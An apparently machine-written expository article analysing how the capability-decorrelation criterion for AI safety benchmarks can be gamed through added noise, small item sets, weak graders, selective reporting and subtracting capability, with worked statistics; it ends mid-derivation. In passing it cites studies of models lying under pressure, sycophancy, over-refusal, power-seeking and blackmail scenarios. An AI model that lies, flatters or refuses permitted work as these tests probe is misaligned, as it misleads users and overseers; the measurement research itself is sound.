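# Gaming the decorrelation criterion for AI safety benchmarks

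## The decorrelation criterion and why authors want to meet it

A machine learning benchmark is a set of test items and a rule that turns a model's responses into a score. Researchers run many models on the same items and compare the results, often on a public leaderboard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes this practice as having developed around capability, where the highest score marks the state of the art and other developers try to beat it. A safety benchmark has the same form, but its score should reflect a *target property*, the safety property its authors set out to measure, such as whether a model lies, helps with crimes, or repeats stereotypes.

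A safety benchmark's score often reflects general capability as well as the safety property it is meant to measure. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, is a well-known example. A larger model knows more, so it answers more of the questions correctly, even if its disposition to tell the truth is unchanged. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. To guard against this, the paper proposes checking whether safety scores rise with capability across many models. The *decorrelation criterion* requires that a safety benchmark's scores show little correlation with general capability across models.

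Authors can meet that demand by measuring something that really is separate from capability. They can also subtract capability from the scores, pick items or models that hide the relationship, or change how answers earn points. None of these requires the benchmark to measure safety any better.

### Computing the capability correlation

The procedure begins with ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues took twelve, among them MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems) and HellaSwag (commonsense completion). With *m* models and *b* benchmarks, the results fill a matrix *B*, in which $B_{ij}$ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. They rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not swamp the others:

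$$Z_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. The weights form a vector of length 1, the first principal component or $PC_1$, and each model's *capability score* is its weighted sum:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} Z_{ij}\,(PC_1)_j$$

This method gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish models, whereas a plain average would weight them all equally. The choice may not matter much. In the comments under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, one of the researchers guessed that averaging would have produced very similar results. It does matter that a single number describes the models tolerably well. The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, and the procedure leaves out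 the rest.

Next, the same *m* models take the safety benchmark, with the score turned round where necessary so that higher means safer. The *capability correlation* is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of scores. Spearman's measure compares ranks and ignores the size of the gaps between models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s rank on capability and its rank on safety, and no models tie, then

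$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Identical orderings give a ρ of 1, reversed orderings give −1, and a value near 0 means that a model's capability rank is little help in predicting its safety rank. If four models rank the same on capability and safety except that the two least capable swap places on the safety test, ρ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%.

They repeat the calculation using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, instead of the capability score. Where no figure was published, they estimate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives them values for 21 of the 26 chat models. A high *compute correlation* means that a developer can get a better safety score with a bigger training run. Using compute also guards somewhat against an odd choice of capability benchmarks, but the protection is limited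 because compute and capability score correlate at 96.5% among the base models.

The *model panel*, the set of models used to compute the correlation, consisted of 27 base models, which simply continue a text, and 26 chat models, which are further tuned to follow instructions. All were open models of the Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation. Their capability scores ranged widely, from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The headline figures are for the chat models, eight of which came from the Qwen1.5 family.

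### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability falls in that range is about as close to capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

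The 40% threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. A correlation of 0.40 on that many models has a 95% interval from about zero to nearly 0.7, even assuming the models are independent draws. They are not, because eight come from one family. So a benchmark just under the threshold might belong with the capability tests.

These are some of the results for chat models.

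| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
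| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility | Seeks less power and advantage in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

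Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability and compute. Benchmarks within the same research area could differ. Among tests of robustness to attack, older ones built from altered or adversarially filtered text correlated highly, while jailbreak tests did not. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation depended on the error formula used. They conclude that verbal arguments about whether a property is "really" separate from capability predict the correlation badly, and that researchers have to measure it.

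The criterion is ambiguous, as the bottom rows of the table show. WMDP's correlation with capability is as strong as QuALITY's but negative, at −87.5%, because a model scores well by not knowing things. Ren and colleagues class WMDP as not prone to safetywashing, and given their purpose they are right, since a developer cannot pass off a more capable model as a safer one on a test where more capable models do worse. But if the criterion is meant to show that a benchmark measures something separate from capability, WMDP has to fail it. Later users of the criterion do not always say which purpose they mean.

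Even the sign of a correlation can depend on scoring conventions. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, which uses a smaller set of 22 chat models, Ren and colleagues report MACHIAVELLI correlations between 0.46 and 0.55 and conclude that power-seeking declines as models improve. The correlations in the longer version are nearly the same size but have the opposite sign, most likely because the two versions treat opposite ends of the scale as safe.

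All of these figures describe open models from 2024. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they added GPT-4o in an appendix, it stood clearly above the rest of the panel. They expected the correlations to change. They note in the forum post that TruthfulQA had followed scale less closely among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might change in the same way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, supports the general caution, reporting that a correlation between capability and misalignment weakened once the panel grew.

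### What a low correlation was for

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety evaluations report their capability correlation, and that benchmark designers look for safety properties decorrelated from capability. They also say developers should not claim a safety gain unless safety has improved relative to everything else, and should not cite highly correlated benchmarks in support. They want benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability because they think norms about proper use are too weak to hold.

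If a benchmark captures a safety property well and correlates highly with capability, the property will probably improve as models improve, so safety researchers can work on something else. The conference version goes further and asks for new safety *techniques* that raise the correlation, so that future models become safer as they become more capable. For example, on the MITRE part of CybersecEval2, which tests refusal to assist in cyberattacks, the capability correlation was −19.6% among base models and 40.4% among chat models. Tuning had done some good, and the correlation had gone from low to not low with no change to the test items. The correlation therefore depends on the panel of models and their training methods as well as the benchmark, and it is a mistake to read it as a grade for the benchmark alone.

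Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark." The conference version explains that a dataset may be too small to detect modest progress, or may measure something else altogether. Their methods section is less careful, and states that a low correlation indicates a benchmark measuring attributes distinct from capability. That cannot be right in general, because scores assigned by coin toss would also be uncorrelated with capability, and they measure nothing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives some cause for concern on this point. It finds that safety benchmarks with the same label agree with each other less than capability benchmarks do, although it does not conclude that they are badly made.

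The criterion also applies only to "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to push up. In the forum post, Ren and colleagues separate these from "diagnostic" benchmarks, which reveal whether models have reached some level of capability, and leave the diagnostic ones out of their analysis. It would make no sense to demand a low capability correlation from a test of whether a model can break into a web server, because the capability is the danger. But the distinction depends on how people use a benchmark, and its items may not show which kind it is. WMDP can measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and it can also serve as a target for methods that remove such knowledge. An author whose benchmark has a high capability correlation therefore has some room to say that it was diagnostic all along.

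### Who wants a low number

Ren and colleagues describe three pressures behind safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory scrutiny, and can do so by reporting safety metrics that rise with every new model. Researchers who apply for grants have reason to describe capability work as safety work. People also often label a project "safety research" because of the team or famous name attached to it, with little examination of its content.

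Before 2024 these pressures favoured benchmarks that improve with scale. The criterion changes the incentive. If a grantmaker or reviewer has learned to distrust a capability correlation of 75%, a benchmark author would much rather report 25%. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, applies here as it does to any score. This can happen without dishonesty, because an author who tries four scoring rules and keeps the one with the lowest correlation can sincerely believe that this follows the advice to design decorrelated benchmarks.

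A commenter on the forum post raised the problem early, objecting that the correlation reflects the history of AI development more than it reflects the benchmark, and that an author could lower it artificially by picking more models with safety interventions applied. One of the researchers agreed that correlations depend on the models and the capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which safety problems will persist with scale. The researcher did not directly address the charge of gaming.

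Formal demands for a low correlation are hard to find, though the idea that safety work should be more than a by-product of capability is older than *Safetywashing*. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with two philanthropic funders, ruled out proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard metrics. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, came closer to a formal demand in March 2024, some months before the paper. Its *SafeBench competition announcement* offered $250,000 for new benchmarks that "must clearly delineate safety and capabilities", but set no correlation threshold.

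According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges assessed nearly a hundred entries on how clearly they measured safety, how beneficial progress on them would be, and how easy the measurements were to evaluate. Decorrelation from general capability was not among these criteria. The eight winners included Cybench, a set of forty professional-level hacking challenges; CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications; and BioLP-bench, which tests whether models can find errors in biological laboratory protocols. All three test dangerous capabilities, so their scores probably follow general capability closely, whether a high score is counted as safe or unsafe.

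The competition's sponsor, Schmidt Sciences, has since asked for broader evidence of validity. Its 2026 call, which offers grants that can exceed $5 million, lists the lack of a credible validity argument among the common reasons benchmark proposals fail. Such an argument gives evidence that the test measures the intended property, predicts behaviour elsewhere, or survives optimisation. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda for the call, asks how to build evaluations that stay valid when someone explicitly optimises against them. Low capability correlation is not among the stated criteria, though an applicant could offer it as part of the validity argument. Open Philanthropy, in a call that closed in April 2025, sought evaluations of capability itself, because it considered the existing ones not on track for the role people expect them to play.

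The pressure comes mostly from what benchmark papers advertise. A few advertised their benchmark's correlation with capability before 2024. Ren and colleagues credit RuLES, a test of rule-following, and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, with reporting it. The clearest later case is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, which cites safetywashing as a motive and puts the separation of honesty from accuracy in its subtitle. For each proposition, the researchers ask the model several times, neutrally, what it believes. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to state something false. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

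This is better evidence than a low correlation alone, because the design defines both quantities and measures them on the same material. But the correlation with honesty is well below zero, so it meets the criterion only if negative values count. The honesty score is also one minus the share of lies, and a model that shows no consistent belief about a proposition does not count as lying. Small models probably have fewer consistent beliefs and so fewer chances to lie, which could account for part of the negative correlation.

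A more recent example is *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate phones. One of its measures has a correlation of 0.906 with general capability, while its conditional safety score has a correlation of 0.239. With only eight models in the panel, the 95% interval around 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, again treating the models as independent.

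## How a correlation can fall without better measurement

A capability correlation of 0.239 could belong to a benchmark that measures safety well or to one that measures hardly anything. A small equation separates the two cases. Let *S* be a model's score on a safety benchmark, *C* its general capability, *T* the target property and *E* random error:

$$S = aC + bT + cE$$

Assume that *C*, *T* and *E* are independent of one another across models and that each has variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of *S* is $a^2+b^2+c^2$. The covariance of *S* with *C* is simply *a*, because *T* and *E* contribute nothing to it, and the covariance of *S* with *T* is *b*. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the two correlations that matter:

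$$\text{corr}(S,C) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2}} \qquad \text{corr}(S,T) = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2}}$$

These are linear correlations, whereas Ren and colleagues use Spearman (rank) correlations. The two differ only slightly for bell-shaped scores, where a linear correlation of 0.80 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.79.

The squares of a benchmark's correlations with capability and with its target, plus the share of variance due to error, add up to 1. A capability correlation of 0.80 therefore limits the target correlation to 0.60, while one of 0.40 allows up to about 0.92. This is a fair argument for the decorrelation criterion, but the variance that capability doesn't explain can just as easily be error as the target property.

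*Gaming* the criterion means lowering a benchmark's reported correlation with capability without raising its correlation with the target property, *T*, across the models its users care about. This counts as gaming whether or not the author intended it. The definition specifies the models users care about because an author can also lower the reported correlation by testing only models of similar capability, which leaves the benchmark unchanged. Readers of a benchmark paper see only the correlation with capability. Nobody can compute the correlation with *T*, because nobody has a direct measurement of it.

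It is generous to assume that *C* and *T* are independent. If a safety property really correlated with capability at 0.60, a perfect measure of it would exceed the 40% line and fail, and an author could pass only by measuring the property less accurately.

### Adding noise

Suppose a benchmark has $a^2 = 0.64$, $b^2 = 0.16$ and $c^2 = 0.20$. The variances sum to 1, so the score correlates at 0.80 with capability and at 0.40 with the target. Adding independent error with a variance of 4 raises the total variance to 5, which divides both correlations by √5, to 0.36 and 0.18. The benchmark then passes the 40% line but measures safety less than half as well as before.

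Noise cannot change the ratio between the two correlations, so the score still reflects capability twice as strongly as it reflects the target. Averaging away the error would restore the correlation with capability to its original 0.80 or higher.

In an honest redesign, by contrast, the author removes most of what made the items depend on knowledge and skill. If $a^2$ falls from 0.64 to 0.04 and nothing else changes, the capability correlation drops to 0.32, much as it did with noise, but the correlation with the target rises to 0.63.

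Some of what moves a score is neither capability, nor safety, nor chance. Models differ in how long their answers run, how readily they refuse, and how well they keep to a format. Call such a trait *X* and give it a term of its own:

$$S = aC + bT + dX + cE$$

If *X* is independent of the rest and $d^2 = 4$, the arithmetic is the same as for noise. But *X* and noise affect reliability, the share of the variation in a score that is not random error, differently. A stylistic trait reappears whenever someone repeats the test, so it does not count as random error.

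| Version of the benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with target | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Less dependence on capability | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Added error, variance 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Added style trait, variance 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

So a reliability check would catch the noisy version, but the stylistic version would score highest on it, above the honest redesign. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, makes the general point that reliability is necessary for validity but does not establish it.

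The style term, *dX*, appears to be large in practice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested whether pairs of benchmarks rank models alike because they share a concept or because they share a scoring format. When formats were divided into those graded by a language model and all others, the regression coefficient was 0.526 for shared format and −0.058 for shared concept. With three formats, the coefficients were 0.275 and 0.138, so shared concept does have some effect, and the comparison covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The same study found that models which score higher on refusing harmful requests tend to score lower on tests of over-refusal, where the right response is to help. A general readiness to refuse would produce that pattern, and it would look the same as good judgement on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

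### Few items, poor graders, floors and ceilings

Using fewer items makes a score noisier, just as adding random numbers to it would. If a model passes each item with probability *p*, its average over *n* items has an error variance of up to $p(1-p)/n$. Suppose error-free scores on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models and correlate at 0.60 with capability. With 400 items and scores around 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points and the observed correlation is about 0.58. With 16 items, the standard error is 12.5 points and the observed correlation is about 0.37.

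Random grading errors have the same effect. If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, a true pass rate of *p* becomes $e + (1-2e)p$, and every difference between models shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. A grader that is wrong 40% of the time shrinks the differences to a fifth of their true size. The 400 items then measure those differences only as well as 400 × 0.2², or 16, correctly graded items would, and the correlation is again 0.37.

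Error rates like that are possible, at least on difficult material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels of four open models' answers to harmful requests, many of them given under attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. But the humans labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right, so accuracy over a whole benchmark would be higher.

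The errors were also partly systematic, since accuracy depended on which model had written the answer. The paper cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Such errors belong in the style term, *dX*, because a model that habitually apologises will benefit every time.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of this disagreement extra items can remove. The study split 350,000 verdicts by language-model graders into variance due to the system under test, the item, the grader and their interactions. Write $\sigma_s^2$ for the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ for the variance that arises because different graders favour different systems. With a single grader, reliability then approaches

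$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

as the number of items grows, and it never exceeds that value. For questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, the ceiling was 0.600 across a panel of nine graders that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 across the six current ones. A correlation shrinks by the square root of reliability, so a current grader with unlimited items would turn 0.80 into about 0.71. That is a real loss, but too small to carry a benchmark across the 40% line unaided. With 30 items and one grader from the larger panel, reliability was 0.463, and 0.80 would become 0.54.

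The design of the grading matters as much as the number of graders. On identical prompts, Anand found that the systems accounted for 4.8% of the variance under a generic rubric and 8.4% under MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. When graders compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986. An author who used the generic rubric, perhaps only for convenience, would report lower correlations with everything, including capability. The choice of metric can likewise raise or lower a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 open models, found that changing the metric can improve it.

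Floors and ceilings can also lower a correlation, because they shrink the real differences between models while some error remains. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes how scores bunch together near the top until the gaps fall within evaluation noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out that a benchmark on which models guess among four options will look steadier than one on which they score 50%, because $p(1-p)$ is smaller at 0.25. But this variance is only a quarter smaller, and when all the models are guessing, there are no real differences between their scores to measure.

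*Safety, or Just Capability?* first tested resistance to jailbreaks with a single role-play prompt. The scores hit a ceiling, with 11 of the 22 models refusing every request and tying for first place. After adjustment for general knowledge, these scores correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts removed the ties, and the correlation rose to 0.72. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the ceiling had probably hidden some real agreement, although averaging three prompts would also have reduced noise.

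The same audit is evidence that noise does not explain every low correlation. The researchers split each benchmark's items at random into halves, correlated the models' scores on the two halves, and corrected for the halved length. The result was at least 0.96 on every test with enough items to resample, including AgentHarm with only 44 behaviours. Noise at that level lowers a correlation by about 2%. Models differed so widely on these tests that a few dozen items could rank them consistently. The exception was a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, at 0.70. But splitting items cannot reveal a grader's consistent bias toward some models, because the same grader marks both halves.

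CrowS-Pairs is a real benchmark that meets the criterion, but its measurements are in doubt. It compares a model's reactions to paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and its capability correlation is 28.5%. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, by Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, examines four datasets of this type and lists pitfalls that threaten their validity as measures of stereotyping. The benchmark's public repository, from a language research group at New York University, now carries a warning about "significant issues with noise and reliability" in the data. Nobody has shown that these faults caused the low correlation. The dataset dates from 2020, four years before *Safetywashing*, so its creators were not trying to satisfy the criterion.

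### Publishing the least correlated draft

An author can also get a low correlation by luck, given enough attempts. Suppose someone drafts ten benchmarks, each with a true capability correlation of 0.55, and tests them on 26 models. Roughly one draft in six will show a correlation below 0.40. If the drafts' sampling errors are independent, there is about an 85% chance that at least one of the ten falls below 0.40, and the lowest will average about 0.29. If the author publishes that one, its expected correlation on a fresh set of models is still 0.55.

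Ten drafts with the same target, run on the same models, would share some of their chance error, so choosing among them would have a smaller effect than if their errors were independent. Some drafts may also be less tied to capability than others. In that case part of the improvement will last, but the published correlation will still tend to be too low.

Selection does more lasting harm when the drafts differ in reliability. An author who compares the original benchmark from the table with its noisy version, and looks only at the capability correlation, will choose the noisy one. Replication on new models can reveal that a draft's correlation was low by chance, but it will not correct this mistake, because the noisy benchmark will have a lower correlation on any panel of models.

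*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how far luck can move a correlation on a small panel of models. In R-Judge, one of its benchmarks, models decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The rate at which models correctly cleared harmless records had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. Its correlation with AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across eighteen. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A benchmark author who compared several drafts on a panel of that size would be choosing among them largely by chance.

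### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The decorrelation criterion relies on the regularity that benchmarks with a low capability correlation often measure something distinct from capability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal, and each corresponds to a way of gaming the criterion.

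In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. Publishing the least correlated of many benchmark drafts is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, so even an honest author who chooses a draft this way should expect its correlation to be somewhat higher on new models.

The *extremal* form arises when selection pushes the proxy to values where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit. Selecting very hard or unusual items can cause the same problem in a benchmark. Among ordinary benchmarks, a lower correlation may well indicate a more distinct property, but if benchmark authors keep selecting items to bring the correlation to zero, they may end up with items that every model fails or guesses on.

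*Causal* Goodhart effects come from intervening on the measure or on something connected to it. In the simplest version, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes grades without teaching anything. Adding noise, subtracting capability from scores and rewriting the scoring rule all lower the correlation in this way, though subtraction and new rules can sometimes also improve measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a related case. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers but not better ones.

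The *adversarial* form requires a second party with its own goals. A reviewer or funder wants valid benchmarks and sets a threshold, while the author wants a publication or a grant. In one version, the second party changes something the first had treated as fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Choosing the model panel is a good example, because a reader who sees a single correlation is likely to think of it as a property of the benchmark. An author could also use any of the other methods adversarially, and the four forms often occur together.

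El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often large gaps between measure and goal occur. In their terms, loosely applied, publishing a lucky draft is a weak case, since the benchmark is no worse than the discarded drafts, and adding noise is a strong case because it makes the benchmark worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the gap is not independent of the goal. This probably applies to safety grading, because graders' errors vary with the model.

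### Whether anyone has done this deliberately

There is no documented case of an author deliberately lowering a benchmark's capability correlation to make it look like a better measure of safety. Ren and colleagues write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety", "intentionally or not", but they mean safetywashing, the opposite practice. A European Commission review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* lists gaming among the systemic problems of AI benchmarking, without referring to decorrelation.

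Ordinary choices of analysis can change a correlation substantially. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that two capability tests, MATH and MuSR, had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 models and about +0.50 among all 4,576 on the same leaderboard. The 188 were the models with publicly available detailed scores, so nobody had chosen them to produce a negative correlation. In the R-Judge data, changing the metric for the same twenty models moved the correlation with MMLU from 0.71 to 0.16. These results show that an author could game the criterion, but not whether any author has.

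The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it never happens, because a benchmark paper normally presents the final version and leaves out abandoned drafts. Many papers also omit basic facts about noise. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four stated whether the authors had run their evaluation more than once.

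## Subtracting capability from safety scores

A benchmark author can remove a benchmark's correlation with capability without changing any test items, by subtracting from each model's safety score the part that its capability predicts. Statisticians call this residualization, and the remainder is the model's *residual score*. The technique is standard and can improve a benchmark, but it brings the correlation to zero whether or not the benchmark measures safety.

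The author starts by fitting a straight line that predicts the safety score $S_i$ of model *i* from its capability score $C_i$:

$$\hat{S}_i = \alpha + \beta C_i, \qquad \beta = \frac{\text{cov}(S,C)}{\text{var}(C)}$$

The residual score is $R_i = S_i - \hat{S}_i$. A positive residual means that the model scored higher on safety than the line predicts for a model of its capability. The covariance between the residuals and capability is then

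$$\text{cov}(R,C) = \text{cov}(S,C) - \beta\,\text{var}(C) = 0$$

The choice of β guarantees this result for any data, even safety scores assigned by coin toss. A zero correlation between residual scores and capability is therefore no evidence about the benchmark.

The guarantee covers only linear correlation with the same capability index on the same set of models. Suppose five models have capability scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 and safety scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Their residuals have a linear correlation of zero with capability but a Spearman correlation of 0.40, because safety levels off and a straight line cannot fit that pattern. This equals the threshold Ren and colleagues use for their rank-based measure.

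Applying the same line to new models is a more informative check, because nothing forces the correlation between their residuals and capability to be zero. Even if the new models follow the same relationship, a line fitted to 26 models will be slightly wrong, so the correlation on a large new set will typically be around 0.2, positive or negative. For a line fitted to eight models, it is typically around 0.4. A low correlation on new models is evidence that the line describes how safety scores vary with capability, but not that the residuals measure safety.

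### When subtraction improves a benchmark

In the variance model from the previous section, the original benchmark had $a^2 = 0.64$ for capability, $b^2 = 0.16$ for the target property and $c^2 = 0.20$ for error. If the author knows each model's true capability and subtracts it perfectly, the remaining score is $bT + cE$, with a variance of 0.36. Its correlation with the target is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, up from 0.40. This subtraction is not gaming, because it makes the benchmark a better measure of its target.

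Subtraction brings this improvement but lowers reliability from 0.80 to 0.44. Capability made up most of the repeatable variation in the scores, and subtraction removes it while leaving all the error. Testing more items can recover some of the lost reliability. Halving the error variance would raise the residual score's reliability to 0.62 and its correlation with the target to 0.78.

Researchers also use subtraction to compare two tests. A *partial correlation* is the correlation between two sets of scores after subtracting from each the part that a third variable predicts. For safety scores *S*, another test's scores *V* and capability *C*, it equals

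$$r_{SV\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SV} - r_{SC}\,r_{VC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{VC}^2)}}$$

The correlation between two safety tests' residuals can take any value, so it can count as evidence, unlike the correlation between residuals and capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* used a rank-based version. It ranked the models on each safety test, regressed both sets of ranks on capability rank, and correlated the residuals. Its capability index was the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

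This procedure produced the partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Resampling the eight model developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, so the researchers tried every combination of values for them on a fine grid. The estimate stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, although the interval included zero when they gave both models high safety scores. This is reasonable evidence that the two tests share something that general knowledge does not explain.

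The audit also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on their developer. The effect size for developer, adjusted for capability, was 0.34 on a test of blackmail and leaking and 0.57 on the jailbreak test, on a scale where 0 means no difference between developers and 1 means that the developer accounts for all the variation. Differences in safety training could explain this, but so could differences in skills that MMLU and GPQA do not test. Most developers also contributed only a few models.

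### When the index misses part of capability

True capability is no easier to observe than true safety, so an author has to subtract an index of it. Any part of capability that the index misses stays in the residual.

Suppose the index shares 70% of its variance with true capability and the rest is unrelated to anything else in the model. The original benchmark's correlation with the index is then 0.80 × √0.7, or 0.67. After subtraction, the reported correlation is 0, but the correlation with true capability is still

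$$\frac{0.8\,(1-0.7)}{\sqrt{1-0.64\times 0.7}} = 0.32$$

The same calculation for other indices gives these results, assuming a panel large enough to ignore sampling error.

| Variance the index shares with true capability | Reported correlation after subtraction | Correlation with true capability | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
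| 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

In this model, even an imperfect index improves the benchmark, and a better index improves it more. But the reported figure is zero in every row. An author who subtracted random numbers could also report zero, even though the benchmark would be unchanged. If the index shares less than about 60% of its variance with true capability, the residual score would still fail the 40% threshold when measured against true capability.

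Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, examine this problem in the social sciences, where researchers often claim that a measure has *incremental validity*, meaning that it predicts something beyond what existing measures predict. Westfall and Yarkoni use simulated data to show how such claims go wrong. The data cover 120 summer days, on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise with temperature. The two have a correlation of 0.49, which falls to −0.02 after controlling for recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33. This false association was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

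A larger sample makes the mistake more likely, because the leftover association is real and more data makes it easier to detect. With correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 16% for 3,000 observations, compared with the nominal 5%. With correlations of 0.6, the same reliability and 30 observations, the rate is 7%. Panels of language models are closer in size to the second case, so false positives from this source should be fairly modest for now. Adding models to the panel would reduce sampling error but would not fix an index that misses part of capability.

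Two safety benchmarks can appear to agree for this reason. Suppose each correlates at 0.80 with true capability and they have nothing else in common. Their raw correlation is 0.64, and after controlling for the 70% index it is still 0.35. An author could mistake that for a shared safety property. This is probably not what happened with AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, because the jailbreak scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the knowledge index. A missing skill could still have contributed, but only one that the index hardly reflects.

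Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the relationships between underlying traits and allow for measurement error. These models work only if their assumptions hold, and an author would need a defensible estimate of how well the index measures capability. The phrase "controlled for" can hide these difficulties. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors often write that they controlled for a variable when they did not.

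### When capability is part of safety

Subtracting even a perfect capability index can distort a safety score if capability contributes to the safety property itself. For example, in a benchmark for whether agents avoid destructive mistakes, an agent needs some technical knowledge to see that a command will delete a customer's records, and an agent that does not see this is less safe. Subtracting capability would remove some of this real difference in safety, which statisticians call *over-adjustment*.

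Let the target be partly capability and partly an independent disposition *U*, such as caution, and let the benchmark measure the target with some error:

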